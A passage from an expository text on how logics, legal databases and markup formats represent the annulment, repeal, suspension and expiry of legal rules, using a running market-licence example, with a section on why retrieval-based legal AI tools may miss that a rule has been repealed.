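Another weakness is that, under the definition of expansion, adding a conclusion has no effect if its opposite already follows. Suppose the town bans stalls in general, and the rule for licence holders prevails over the ban. Once the licence rule is gone, the ban implies that Dana may not rent a stall, so the program can't directly restore Dana's right to rent one. It can restore the licence, from which the right follows again. But then it can't let Dana keep the stall while ending the licence, which is the kind of result jurists wanted for the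 needy tenant.

### Changes that reach into the past

Governatori and Rotolo accept that restoring conclusions removes some of the earlier difficulties. Their remaining objection concerns retroactive changes. Suppose a town starts with the rule set T0, adds a rule to get T1, and then removes a different rule to get T2. If the town backdates the removal to T0, the program could undo the addition, take the rule out of T0, and then redo the addition. This is like correcting an early entry in an account book and recalculating the later balances.

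Deleting a rule fails to capture the difference once a backdated change has itself altered the past. Suppose T0 is the law in January, when Dana has paid 100 euros but the town has no rules about licences. In March the town adopts A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C and backdates both to January. T0 now contains both rules, so Dana counts as having had a licence in January. In April the town removes A ⇒ B, also with effect from January. T0 now contains only B ⇒ C, so Dana no longer counts as having had a licence then.

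There are now two versions of T0, one as seen from March and one as seen from April. (The law as it stood in January, with no licence rules, is a third.) The procedure keeps only the latest version, although people may still need the earlier one. Suppose an inspector checked in March whether Dana had needed a licence in January, found that Dana had one, and closed the case. The inspector's decision was right under the March version but wrong under the April version.

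The difficulty is that a rule enters the legal system on one date and takes effect from another. A sequence T0, T1, T2 can record only one of these dates, so Governatori and Rotolo use two time-lines in the second part of their paper.

### Do the later replies answer the objection?

Rotolo soon softened the criticism in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (2010), which finds that, under some restrictions, ideas from base revision can capture "some significant aspects" of annulment, repeal and derogation. Base revision changes the rules instead of the full set of their conclusions, so it avoids absurd results like the one about Nino's tax.

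This is a limited concession. In the same year, Governatori and Rotolo published a longer paper in which they argued that their framework with two time-lines overcomes the difficulties of both belief revision and base revision, so Rotolo probably did not see base revision as a full replacement. Restricted methods can still be useful. A program that only has to work out what someone owes under the law as it now stands can safely overwrite earlier versions of the past. It needs those versions only when someone asks what the law looked like from an earlier viewpoint.

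In a later paper, *Legal contractions*, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2013) suggest that part of the trouble was looking for a single operation. They argue that "legal contraction" covers three different things: removing rules, adding exceptions and changing priorities. On this view, a defeater is a poor way to annul a rule but a good way to add an exception to one.

Maranhão and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating validity from efficacy. They argue that AGM methods better represent which rules belong to the legal system, while methods that block or enable rules better represent which ones produce effects. This fits the failures of 2008 well. A defeater ends a rule's efficacy but leaves it valid. Deletion ends both its validity and its efficacy, because the program has no other source of effects. Neither method provides what repeal needs, which is a rule that is no longer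 valid but still has effects for old facts.

With their own model, they also answer the complaint that belief revision confuses rules with facts. The model uses input/output logic, which represents each rule as a pair of a condition and a consequence. The facts of a case are the input, and the resulting obligations are the output. Contraction removes only pairs, so a correction to Nino's income could not change the tax law. To remove an unwanted result, the model finds every minimal group of rules that produces it and removes at least one rule from each.

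The deletion model is most useful when it is unclear which rule should go. Maranhão and colleagues discuss whether Brazilian police with a search order, but no order to intercept communications, may read the messages on a seized phone. The rules conflict if a stored message counts both as data, which police may search as property, and as communication, which they may not intercept. Removing any one of five rules would end the conflict. In 2014 a Brazilian court in effect dropped the rule that messages count as data, and in 2016 it dropped the rule that they count as communication. But when a court annuls a named rule, everyone knows which rule has gone. The uncertainty is about the rule's effects, and the model helps less with those.

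Deleting a rule fails to capture the difference mainly because rules in the AGM approach normally carry no information about when they apply. The obligations at any moment are those that follow from the rules valid at that moment, so a repealed rule loses its past effects, as it did under deletion in 2008. Maranhão and colleagues say that researchers can add time labels, but they leave open how to integrate validity and efficacy. There is also a problem with the recovery postulate, which requires that taking a rule out and putting it back restores the original system. For some input/output logics, recovery and four other basic postulates for contraction can't all hold together.

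Tamargo, Martinez, Rotolo and Governatori have since added dates to belief revision. In an example from Tamargo and colleagues, people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 are exempt from a tax from 1984 to 1986. A new government withdraws the exemption for 1985 and 1986, an agreement with labour unions restores it for 1985, and the legislature then withdraws it for both years. Their method replaces the original rule with one that covers only 1984. This ends the rule for some years and keeps its effects for others, which plain deletion can't do.

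The same idea would work for Dana's licence. The program could repeal the licence rule by narrowing it to payments made before 1 April, and annul it by deleting it. The 2008 objection to plain deletion is therefore correct, but putting dates in the rules is enough to meet it for ordinary repeals.

The objection about rival pasts is harder to answer. In the tax example, the final rule covers only 1984 and doesn't show that the exemption for 1985 was temporarily restored. Someone who left the 1985 tax unpaid during that time would look like an ordinary defaulter. To judge whether that person acted reasonably, a court would need to know what the rules for 1985 were when the payment was due, as well as what the legislature later decided they should have been.

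## How does a logic with two time-lines separate annulment from repeal?

A program can recover the 1985 rules as they stood when the payment was due if it records two times for every rule, the time at which the rule applies and the time from which someone looks at the law. In the second part of their 2008 paper, Governatori and Rotolo use this idea to build a version of temporal defeasible logic. Temporal defeasible logic adds dates to defeasible logic, the system for rules with exceptions that they used in the first part.

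### Versions and the dates inside them

In this logic, a legal system is a sequence of versions. Each version is the whole body of rules as it stands at one moment, and it has its own time-line covering the past, present and future.

A retroactive change therefore does not alter earlier versions. The town adopted the licence rule in March and backdated it to January, so the rule appears at January on the March version's inner time-line, but not in the January version. Removing the rule in April doesn't change the March version, so a court can still judge the inspector who closed Dana's case by the law as it looked in March.

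The notation r^t@t′ stands for the content of rule r at time t, seen from version t′. For the licence rule, r^January@January is empty because the town had not yet made the rule. The content of r^January@March is that anyone who has paid 100 euros has a licence, and r^January@April is empty again.

Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, in *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* (2007), explain the same idea as a search. If a court in 2005 annuls a law from 2001, a search from the viewpoint of 2007 for the laws in force in 2001 won't find it, but the same search from the viewpoint of 2001 will.

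A rule's conditions and conclusions also have dates. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a tax rule in force from 1 January sets the top tax rate on 28 February at 50% if a person's income for the previous year is above $100,000 on 31 January. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. For an employee whose income passed the threshold on 4 January, the rate is 50% if she files her return on 20 January and 30% if she files it after 15 February, because the rate depends on which rule is in force when she works it out.

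To answer a question, the program selects a version, picks out the rules in force in that version at the chosen time, and then checks whether their conditions hold on the right dates. Priorities between rules can also vary with time. Under the 2007 water restrictions in South East Queensland, for example, the permission for odd-numbered houses to water their gardens prevailed on Tuesdays, but not on Mondays, over the general ban.

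### Rules that change rules

In ordinary defeasible logic, the program takes the rules as given. In a logic with two time-lines, it must first prove that a rule has a particular content at a particular time and in a particular version. It often does this with a meta-rule, a rule whose conclusion is another rule. For example, a meta-rule might provide that if the town council votes for repeal, the licence rule has no effect from 1 April.

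A rule can have only one content at each time in each version. If two meta-rules give it different contents, the program needs a priority between them, as with any other conflict. According to the 2007 paper, nobody can both reword a rule and annul or repeal it with effect from the same time in the same version. The logic also has unmodifiable rules, whose content is the same at all times and in all versions. These represent the parts of some constitutions that even a constitutional amendment can't change.

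### What carries over into a new version

A persistent conclusion, such as a licence, lasts until something ends it, while a transient one holds only at a single moment. The logic applies the same distinction to rules and to the step from one version to the next. A rule normally persists into later versions until someone removes it.

A conclusion can still hold after a rule that produced it has been removed. Suppose that under one rule, anyone who pays on day 10 has a licence from day 20 onwards. Under another, in force on day 15, anyone with a licence on day 30 may rent a stall that day. The first rule exists only in version 1. In that version, the program can work out by day 15 that Dana, who paid on day 10, will be allowed to rent a stall on day 30. If conclusions carry over between versions, this one still holds in version 2.

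In the 2007 logic, annulment and repeal both replaced the rule with the same blank. The only difference was that the old conclusions carried over into the next version after a repeal but not after an annulment. If carrying over is a setting for the whole logic, though, the logic can't represent a court annulling one rule on the same day that parliament repeals another.

Blocking only the annulled rule's own conclusion leaves in place other conclusions that were derived from it. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule leads from a to b and another from b to c. The first rule is annulled at time 20, backdated to time 10. Even if the program stops b from holding after time 20, it already derived c at time 10, so c continues. A rule may start many such chains, which Governatori and colleagues call a serious computational problem. In 2008, Governatori and Rotolo acknowledged that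 their earlier work had proposed blocking the old conclusions without offering a technical way to do it.

### Void rules and empty rules

The 2008 logic distinguishes repeal from annulment by the value it gives the removed rule. Repeal makes the rule void, written ⊥. A void rule still exists but has no conclusion, like an entry in a statute book that reads "Section 12 (repealed)". Annulment makes the rule empty, written ∅, meaning that no rule exists at that time.

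One condition for the program to carry an old conclusion into a new version is that the rule behind the conclusion is not empty in that version. A void rule meets this condition, so conclusions drawn from it before the repeal survive.

The papers don't use the two terms consistently. The 2005 and 2007 papers call ⊥ the "empty rule" and use it for annulment. The 2008 paper's discussion first uses ∅ for both kinds of removal, and later uses ⊥ once where annulment requires ∅. Its formal definitions, however, clearly use "void" for repeal and "empty" for annulment.

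In many cases, the date of the removal matters as much as the value. Tamargo and colleagues write out both removals of the Italian statute that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister. A repeal in 2011 makes the statute void from 2011. An annulment in 2011 makes it empty from 2008, and the program adds a defeater (a rule that only blocks a conclusion) against the suspension of proceedings. Both changes belong to the 2011 version. After the repeal, the statute keeps its original content for 2008 to 2010 on that version's inner time-line, so a judge in 2011 can still work out that proceedings were suspended in 2009.

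The difference between void and empty is decisive when a repeal is backdated, because the rule then has no earlier period in which it keeps its content.

### The four-rule example

Governatori and Rotolo test both operators on such a case, with three facts and four rules. The letters are theirs, and the market reading is added here to make them easier to follow.

| Letter | Market reading |
|---|---|
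| a (fact) | Dana has paid 100 euros |
| c (fact) | Dana is insured |
| f (fact) | Dana is a veteran |
| b | Dana has a licence |
| d | Dana may rent a stall |
| e | Dana may use the market car park |

The rules are:

- **r1:** a ⇒ b. Anyone who has paid has a licence.
- **r2:** b, c ⇒ d. Anyone with a licence and insurance may rent a stall.
- **r3:** d ⇒ e. Anyone who may rent a stall may use the car park.
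- **r4:** f ⇒ e. Veterans may use the car park.

In version 1, all six statements hold at time 10. Version 2 then removes r1 with effect from time 10.

A repeal adds a single rule, which makes r1 void from time 10. Because r1 is void and not empty, b carries over from version 1. Nothing blocks d or e, so they carry over too. Dana keeps the licence, the right to rent a stall and the use of the car park.

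For an annulment, the program first finds everything that might depend on the licence. It starts with b and adds the conclusion of every rule that has b among its conditions, which gives d. It then does the same with d, which gives e, and stops when it finds nothing new. The result, {b, d, e}, is the dependence set. It includes e, even though r4 also supports e, because e might depend on b.

The program then introduces auxiliary statements of the form ann(x), meaning that x has lost its ground because of the annulment. For the four-rule example, it adds eight rules:

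| Added rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| r1 is empty from time 10 | Removes the licence rule |
| Defeater against b | Stops the licence from carrying over |
| ⇒ ann(b) | Marks the licence as annulled |
| c, ann(b) ⇒ ann(d) | Copies r2, to pass the mark on to the stall |
| Defeater against d if ann(d) holds | Stops the right to a stall from carrying over |
| ann(d) ⇒ ann(e) | Copies r3, to pass the mark on to the car park |
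| Defeater against e if ann(e) holds | Would stop the use of the car park |
| f ⇒ ¬ann(e) | Protects the use of the car park, because r4 supports it independently |

The licence no longer holds because its rule is now empty, and a defeater also blocks it. The mark on the licence, together with Dana's insurance, produces a mark on the right to rent a stall, so that right no longer holds either. Without these extra rules, the right would have remained, since nobody revoked r2 and its conditions held when the program first applied it.

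The car park is harder because two of the added rules conflict. The copy of r3 leads to ann(e), but the rule based on r4 leads to ¬ann(e) and prevails. The program therefore can't prove ann(e), the defeater against e never applies, and r4 still gives Dana the use of the car park.

The printed text contains a slip at this last step, where it states that ann(e) is provable and then that it is not. The first statement must be about ¬ann(e), which the construction gives and the rest of the argument depends on. The general definition also omits the priority between the two conflicting rules, although the example requires it.

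| At time 10, seen from version 2 | After repeal | After annulment |
|---|---|---|
| b: licence | Holds | Falls |
| d: right to rent a stall | Holds | Falls |
| e: use of the car park | Holds | Holds, through r4 |

### Two cases the example does not test

The licence has only one ground in this example. Suppose the town also gave every veteran a licence. Dana should then keep both the licence and the stall after the annulment of r1. But the defeater against b has no conditions, and the definition doesn't let any other rule prevail over it, so Dana loses both. Governatori and Rotolo corrected this fault in the first part of their paper by letting every other rule for b prevail over the defeater. The same correction would work here if the program also stopped marking b as annulled whenever another rule supported it.

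It is also unclear whether the construction gives the right result after time 10. The conclusion of r3 is persistent, but that of r4 is transient, so r4 supports e only at time 10. Dana should therefore have no right to use the car park at time 11 unless r4 applies again. But the rule based on r4 defeats ann(e), which was the only obstacle to the persistent e that r3 produced in version 1. Dana's right, which should now depend on veteran status alone, could then last as long as the annulled right would have.

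These faults are in the details and don't affect the central idea. But the paper's own example would not reveal either of them, so a program needs tests with several combinations of grounds and dates before anyone relies on it.

### Suspension as a void rule with an end date

None of the papers from 2005, 2007 and 2008 has an operator for suspension, and Governatori and Rotolo also present their longer 2010 version as a model of abrogation and annulment. In 2005, Governatori and colleagues listed changes to a rule's dates as one of four main kinds of modification but did not model them. They remarked that a transient meta-rule could produce a "temporary annulment", because its effect would last only while its condition held.

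Their later tools are enough to build a suspension, though this reconstruction is not an operator from any of these papers. Suspending the licence rule for April takes two meta-rules, adopted at the same time. The first makes the rule void from 1 April. The second restores its old content from 1 May and prevails over the first from that day. The rule should be made void rather than empty because a suspended rule stays valid, whereas an empty rule would no longer exist for a legislature to amend.

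This gives the right results for the market. Dana's licence continues because it is persistent and began before April. A newcomer who pays on 10 April gets no licence that month. On 1 May the rule operates again without a new vote, because the April version already provides for its return.

Whether the newcomer then has to pay again depends on how the program records the payment. If "has paid" is a lasting fact, the rule gives the newcomer a licence on 1 May. If the rule covers only payments made while it operates, the April payment doesn't count. The town's order would have to specify which applies.

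Without the second meta-rule, the suspension has no end date, and the program represents it exactly as it does a repeal. This fits the earlier test, under which a suspension that lasts until someone decides to end it works like a repeal. Lawyers normally regard a repealed rule as no longer part of the legal system, but in this logic the rule stays in the system with no content. The logic therefore treats repeal more as a loss of efficacy than as a loss of validity.

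Suspending the licences themselves is harder. The program could add a defeater against Dana's licence for April, but a persistent conclusion continues only if nothing interrupts it, so the licence would not resume in May. The town would have to add another rule to restore the licence, or block only its use.

### Rules with an expiry date

*Changes to Temporary Norms* (Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo, 2017) extends the logic to rules that expire. It gives a rule a duration, such as six months from 1 January, instead of marking it only as persistent or transient. An Italian government decree, for example, lapses after sixty days unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law.

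A legislature can move a rule's end date earlier or later, and in either case it can keep or suppress the rule's effects between the old date and the new one, which gives four operators. Each operator creates one copy of the rule with the new end date and another covering only the period between the two dates, then repeals or annuls the second copy. Repeal suppresses the rule for that period but keeps its effects, while annulment suppresses both.

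One of their examples is a law that lets people fish in ponds without a licence from January to June 2016, provided they obtain one by the end of June. Because the licensing office is slow, the government decides at the end of May to extend this permission until the end of July, but it leaves the deadline for applications unchanged.

In another example, companies that declare a need in the first month can deduct a fixed amount from their monthly tax payments for three months. The government later extends the deduction by three months. Companies that declared in time continue to benefit, but others can't join. Like the repeal of the licence rule in the case of Dana and the newcomers, an extension can preserve a rule's benefits for people who already have them while excluding everyone else.

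The operator names are confusing because "forward annulment" moves the end date earlier in one part of the paper and later in another. A program should instead record the new end date separately from what happens to the rule's effects.

Cristani and colleagues also prove that temporary rules need no new kind of logic. A temporary rule is equivalent to a lasting rule plus a repeal scheduled for its expiry date, and the work of translating one into the other grows in proportion to the number of statements involved. Repealing a rule after it has expired can still have an effect. If a tax law covers one year and the payment falls due in the next, repealing the expired law can prevent the payment.

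### Cutting dates out of a rule

Some of the same researchers have looked for a simpler method. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) attaches time intervals to the conditions and conclusions of rules and defines one operation for adding a new rule that may contradict old ones.

Suppose flower sellers may trade from January to December, and the town adds a rule that they may not trade in April. The program finds every minimal group of facts and rules that together imply they may trade at some time in April. In each group, it removes April from the dates of the statements that directly give the permission. It then adds the new rule. The old permission now covers January to March and May to December.

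This comes close to a suspension, because the permission returns in May without another decision. It differs from the suspension that a void licence rule produces, which keeps newcomers from getting licences but leaves Dana's alone. Cutting April out of the conclusion "has a licence" would stop Dana's licence for that month and restore it in May. Temporal defeasible logic can't do this so easily.

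Tamargo and colleagues prove that their operation is the only kind that satisfies five conditions:

- The new rule always enters the system.
- Nothing else enters with it.
- The result contains no contradiction at any time, unless the new rule contradicts itself.
- Two new rules that conflict with exactly the same parts of the old law remove the same parts.
- An old rule survives for any period in which it doesn't help to produce a contradiction with the new one.

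The first condition suits a parliament, whose latest statute normally prevails, but not a town council whose new rule conflicts with a national law. The method also has no sequence of versions, so it works well for finding what the law now provides for each month but can't show what the law for April was in March.

### Can a retroactive change undo a later one?

Rules also determine who may change the law. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), King, Dignum and Jonker ask what happens when someone retroactively changes one of those rules. They use rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", such as "a majority vote counts as a change in the law". They, too, give each version of the law its own time-line.

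In their main example, a parliament and a monarch can both change rules, even retroactively:

1. Parliament makes a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white.
2. Someone builds a fence and so has a duty to paint it.
3. The monarch cancels the rule retroactively, and the duty disappears.
4. Parliament retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules.

After the fourth step, the monarch counts as having had no power to act at the third. The cancellation therefore fails, and both the fence rule and the duty to paint come back. A retroactive change can thus make an earlier rule change illegal even if it was legal at the time. The old rule revives here without any decision about it, so a lawmaker who removes a power retroactively needs to check everything that anyone did with that power.

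The result is harsh on an owner who left the fence unpainted after the monarch's decision. King and colleagues show how to prevent such a result in a different case, where the UK made some residents with shares in foreign partnerships liable to tax for past years. In their model, a retroactive change fails if it would impose a past duty to pay tax on someone who had no such duty in the previous version. A similar condition on the duty to paint would have stopped parliament from reviving it.

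The tax example also shows the danger of checking each part of a change separately. The government tries to replace its current tax rule with an older, broader one, backdated to the start. Removing the current rule passes the test because it imposes no new duty on anyone, but restoring the older rule fails. This leaves the country with no tax rule, which nobody wanted. A better test would treat the replacement as one decision that succeeds or fails as a whole.

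The model's condition comes from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids retroactive criminal punishment. A backdated tax bill is not in itself a punishment, so Article 7 protects taxpayers less than the model does.

Some rule changes would remove the power needed to make them. Suppose parliament votes to remove its own power to make retroactive removals, with effect from a date before the vote. If the vote succeeded, parliament would have had no power to hold it. The program treats such a vote as having no effect and keeps the existing rules. In general, it searches for a history in which every rule change is consistent with the powers that existed after all the changes, and it gives priority to histories in which more changes succeed. The paper proves that at least one consistent history always exists.

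According to King and colleagues, Governatori and Rotolo's meta-rules can't express conditions of this kind, because each meta-rule depends on only one state of affairs. A test for new retroactive duties has to compare two versions of the past.

### What the program and its users must supply

Repeal adds one rule, however many others depend on the repealed one. Annulment adds three rules for the annulled rule itself, two for each rule that depends on it, and one for each independent rule that supports an affected conclusion. If 50 rules depended on the licence, directly or through other rules, annulling it would add at least 103 rules. Tamargo and colleagues concede that the general procedure for blocking past effects can be "very complex".

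Reasoning in basic defeasible logic takes time proportional to the size of the problem. But Cristani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet studied how computationally hard reasoning becomes with two time-lines, or whether a program can always reach an answer.

Missing information is probably a bigger practical problem than computing time. The dependence set contains only conclusions that formal rules connect. If a bank lent Dana money because of the licence, and no rule in the program links loans to licences, the program will not flag the loan when the licence is annulled. It would also miss an official's decision that relied on the licence without recording it as a reason.

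Even with complete records, lawyers must classify a removal as annulment or repeal and choose its date before the program can start. They must also decide whether a licence lasts until something ends it, which rules prevail over others, and which rules nobody may change. The logic works out the consequences of these choices but does not justify them. If a court annuls a rule only for the future, as Austria's normally does, a user who enters "annulment" with the rule's original date will get the wrong answer.

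The two operators also don't cover cases where only some effects survive, such as a repeal that lets the needy tenant keep the housing but not the status. Someone would have to choose by hand which effects to block and add a defeater for each.

Named operators are still better than unrestricted editing of the rules. Cristani and colleagues prove that unrestricted editing can turn any version of a legal system into any other. A reader could not tell from the resulting text whether a parliament had repealed the licence rule or a court had annulled it, and Dana's right to the stall depends on which happened.

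## How do legal databases record when a rule applied?

A legal database can distinguish a repeal from an annulment only if its editors record more than a rule's text and one date. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a law made in 2007 that would stop people from retiring at 60 from 2009 onwards. A new government removes it in 2008. A single date cannot show that the law belonged to the legal system for about a year but was never in force.

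Database designers distinguish valid time, the period in which a fact holds, from transaction time, the period in which the database records it. A database that stores both is called bitemporal. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) applies the distinction to law. A rule's valid time is when it has legal effect, and its transaction time is when the official system recorded it. One date is often enough, but a database that stores only one can give wrong answers when a law takes effect some time after publication, when it covers earlier events, or when the publisher corrects the official text.

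### A law made in 2001 and annulled in 2005

An example from Governatori and colleagues, a law from 2001 that a court annulled in 2005, shows how a bitemporal database works. Suppose both events fell on 1 January of those years, and a court needs to know whether the law governed something that happened in 2003.

In 2001 the database's editors enter the law as applying from that year, with no end date. In 2005 they mark this entry as out of date, without deleting it, and add whatever should replace it. To find out whether the law applied in 2003 according to the database in 2004, a program checks whether any entry current in 2004 covers 2003. To answer the same question as of 2007, it checks the entries current in 2007.

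| What happened in 2005 | Period covered by the new entries | Did the law govern the 2003 case, as seen from 2004? | As seen from 2007? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | None | Yes | No |
| Repeal | 2001 to 2004 | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension for one year | 2001 to 2004, and again from 2006 | Yes | Yes |

After the annulment, both answers are correct. A judge who decides the 2003 case in 2007 needs the later view. Anyone judging an official who applied the law in 2004, such as the inspector who closed Dana's case, needs the earlier one. If the editors had overwritten the original entry, the earlier view would be lost. If they had only added an end date of 2005, the annulment would look like a repeal, and the answer from 2007 would be wrong.

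An empty result shows that the annulled law did not govern the case, but an older law may have returned in its place, as in Portugal. The editors have to enter that revival separately.

Transaction time also differs slightly from the viewpoint in the logic of versions, which depends on when the law changed. If the editors enter the annulment a month late, a search for the position as recorded on 15 January 2005 will still find the law, although the court had already annulled it. A carefully designed database therefore also records the date of the ruling.

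### Akoma Ntoso

Akoma Ntoso is a format for statutes, judgments and parliamentary records. It uses XML, a system of labels that programs can read. The standards organisation OASIS publishes the format and explains how it works in *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0. Part 1* (2018).

The format separates a statute as a lasting whole (the "work") from each version of its text (an "expression") and each published form of that version (a "manifestation"). In one sample, the act dates from November 2011, the version from December 2013 and the XML edition from January 2016, when an editor marked up the text. The last date roughly corresponds to transaction time. A document can contain the original text, one amended version, or pieces of several versions side by side, in which case section 2 might appear twice with different dates.

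Each document also has a life cycle, which is a list of dated events and the documents that caused them. Editors use these events to mark the start and end of the periods of force and efficacy. The following fragment, modelled on the samples from OASIS, records an ordinary repeal of the 2001 law:

```xml
<lifecycle source="#editor">
  <eventRef eId="e1" date="2001-01-01" source="#law" type="generation"/>
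  <eventRef eId="e2" date="2005-01-01" source="#repealAct" type="repeal"/>
</lifecycle>
<temporalData source="#editor">
  <temporalGroup eId="g1">
    <timeInterval refersTo="#inforce" start="#e1" end="#e2"/>
    <timeInterval refersTo="#efficacy" start="#e1"/>
  </temporalGroup>
</temporalData>
```

The law's force ends in 2005, but its efficacy has no end date because courts still apply it to older facts. The fragment does not limit the continuing efficacy to those facts, so a program would need another rule to do so. The retirement law is easier to record in this format. Its life cycle would contain one event in 2007 and another in 2008, with no period of force.

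OASIS's *Attribute eventType / @type* lists generation, amendment and repeal as types of life-cycle event, but not annulment or suspension. Editors can add detail with other labels, including the six changes to force in OASIS's *Simple Type ForceMods* and the seven changes to efficacy in its *Simple Type EfficacyMods*. They can also label pieces of text with statuses from OASIS's *Attribute enactment / @status*, such as "removed" and "temporarilyRemoved".

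| Type of removal | Closest labels | What the labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | "unconstitutionality" (force), "retroactivity" (efficacy) | How far back the ruling reaches, and which derived effects fall |
| Repeal | "repeal" (event or text), "endOfEnactment" (force) | Which rights and penalties survive |
| Suspension | "inapplication" (efficacy), "temporarilyRemoved" (text) | Whether the rule has stopped for everyone or only for some people |

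The label "unconstitutionality" gives the reason for removing a rule but doesn't describe the result. An Austrian annulment for the future and a Belgian one that applies from the statute's first day would both get this label, and only the dates could distinguish them. The label also doesn't fit a regulation that a court annuls for conflicting with an ordinary statute. "Inapplication" is ambiguous in the same way as the Italian phrase *non si applicano*, which can introduce either an exception or a suspension. Postponement is clearer because force and efficacy each have a label for it.

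Other labels can also leave it unclear whether a rule's past effects survived. Governatori and colleagues point out that when a temporary decree does not pass into law, the legal system treats it as if it had never existed, as after an annulment. The label "expiration", which OASIS's *Simple Type LegalSystemMods* includes, could suggest that such a decree lost only its future effects.

The life cycle rests on the assumptions that every event has a definite date and that a specific document caused it. The implied repeal of Wisconsin's old abortion ban fits neither well, so an editor would have to choose a date that the legislature never set.

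A law may also take effect only if an uncertain future event happens, such as the approval of an EU regulation. Palmirani (2019), in *How to use Mod element for changing the time of entry*, explains that such conditions are fairly common. Palmirani, who co-edited the Akoma Ntoso standard, represents them by combining Akoma Ntoso with a second format, LegalRuleML.

### LegalRuleML

Akoma Ntoso describes legal documents, while LegalRuleML represents the rules in them, including their conditions, conclusions and exceptions. The distinction is useful because a provision may contain several rules or only part of one. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* became a standard in August 2021.

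To record time in LegalRuleML, an editor combines a status, a change in that status and a date, and then attaches the combination to a rule. In plain words, the entries for a repeal of the 2001 law would be:

| Rule | Status | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of 2001 | In force | Starts | 1 January 2001 |
| Law of 2001 | Has legal effects | Starts | 1 January 2001 |
| Law of 2001 | In force | Ends | 1 January 2005 |

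LegalRuleML is meant to cover rules that are repealed, annulled or suspended, so it comes closer than Akoma Ntoso to having a name for all three kinds of removal. A suspension needs one entry for its start and, if it has an end date, another for its end.

A status label such as "annulled" does not show how far back the annulment reaches. If an editor records that a law's annulment starts on 1 January 2005 but not that it reaches back to 2001, a program might conclude that the law governed a 2003 case. The label also does not identify the permits, debts or penalties that depended on the law. LegalRuleML can represent defeasible rules, but a programmer would have to write the ones that block those effects.

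### The European Legislation Identifier

The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) is a shared system for identifying and describing laws online, set up by national publishers of legislation. According to de Martim, it has separate dates for when a law enters into force and when it applies. Both are necessary for laws like the EU's AI Act, whose duties on high-risk systems were postponed. If a database gave only the date the Act entered into force, a company might think it was already breaking those duties.

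Both of these dates concern valid time. They don't record when the database's editors learned of a change, so they can't by themselves show how the law appeared in 2004.

A simple status gives even less information about the past. *LegalForceStatus*, a list derived from ELI for labelling web pages, has three values: in force, not in force and partially in force. After 2005, "not in force" would fit the 2001 law whether a court had annulled it or parliament had repealed it. The label is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the law binds anyone today.

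### Can AI search detect that a rule has been removed?

Many legal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer based on them. The search often converts texts into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that this kind of search can't infer that a rule is obsolete. A rule ends because of a legal event, such as a repeal or a court ruling, and that event need not change the rule's words. The text of a repealed law matches a question just as well on the day after the repeal as on the day before. (An AI agent's memory has the same weakness if it keeps an instruction but not its withdrawal.)

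De Martim gives the example of Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing to the list in 2000. If someone asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, a program may retrieve the current list, and the model may wrongly answer yes. Successive versions of the article share most of their words, so textual similarity is a poor way to choose between them.

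Storing every version of a law isn't enough by itself, because unamended provisions appear again in each version and the copies can crowd out more useful results. If the collection instead contains the original law and its amendments, the model has to work out the text for a given date, often from amendments that state only the new wording.

Court rulings can also change the law while its text stays the same, and even a perfect record of the text would not show these changes. Brazil's constitutional provision on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed prison sentences to begin after a conviction on appeal. It reversed this position in 2009, restored it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019.

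Formats such as Akoma Ntoso help only if the search system uses the dates they record. De Martim points out that common search systems split marked-up laws into passages and often drop the labels or store them where they don't affect the results.

The evidence for this argument is limited. De Martim uses real Brazilian legal history, but describes what a system might do with it and reports no benchmark comparison of existing systems. The paper also cites court filings that contained precedents invented by AI, such as those in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), and a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools still produced false content in a substantial fraction of answers. These sources show that legal AI makes serious errors, but inventing a precedent is a different error from relying on a real law that has been repealed. De Martim's view that retrieval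 has shifted errors from the first kind towards the second is an interpretation.

The narrow claim still holds, because the similarity between a question and a law contains no information about what a court did later. But an AI system may also retrieve the repealing act or the judgment, and a capable model can read this alongside the law and work out that the law has been removed. De Martim objects that the answer then depends on the model's inference and on whether the search found the right documents. Experiments are needed to show how often current systems fail at this.

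Ordinary tests may miss the error because they often check whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages, which may include a law that a court has annulled. Testers could do better by asking about the 2003 case twice, once as seen from 2004 and once as seen from 2007.

De Martim proposes that fixed database functions, rather than a language model, determine which version of a rule applied on a given date. The model would only interpret the user's question and write up the result. If the model wrote its own database queries, it could omit the condition that excludes repealed versions, and the query would still run without an error message. Where lawyers disagree about an implied repeal, the system should flag the question for a person. De Martim cites their earlier work as proof that one system can combine these features, but concedes that no widely documented system yet meets the full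 standard.

This division of work makes sense for the 2003 case because finding the right entry requires no judgment once the entries exist. The drawback is that legal experts have to enter and check every change. If they record the 2005 annulment as a repeal, the database will return the same wrong answer every time.

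## When can an authority take back a decision people have relied on?

A permit, grant or benefit applies a general rule to one person. If the authority that issued it later discovers a mistake, it may want to withdraw the decision, but the recipient may already have spent the money. Because the decision concerns one person, the rules for withdrawing it can depend more on what that person knew, said and did than the rules for annulling a statute, where a court has to choose a date that suits thousands of people at once.

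### The French four-month limit

Under Article L240-1 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration, *abrogation* ends a decision for the future, much as repeal ends a rule, while *retrait*, or withdrawal, also removes it for the past, as annulment does. *Section IV* (2020), a textbook chapter from Revue générale du droit, explains that the rules on both were long a complicated mix of statutes and case law before the code brought them together.

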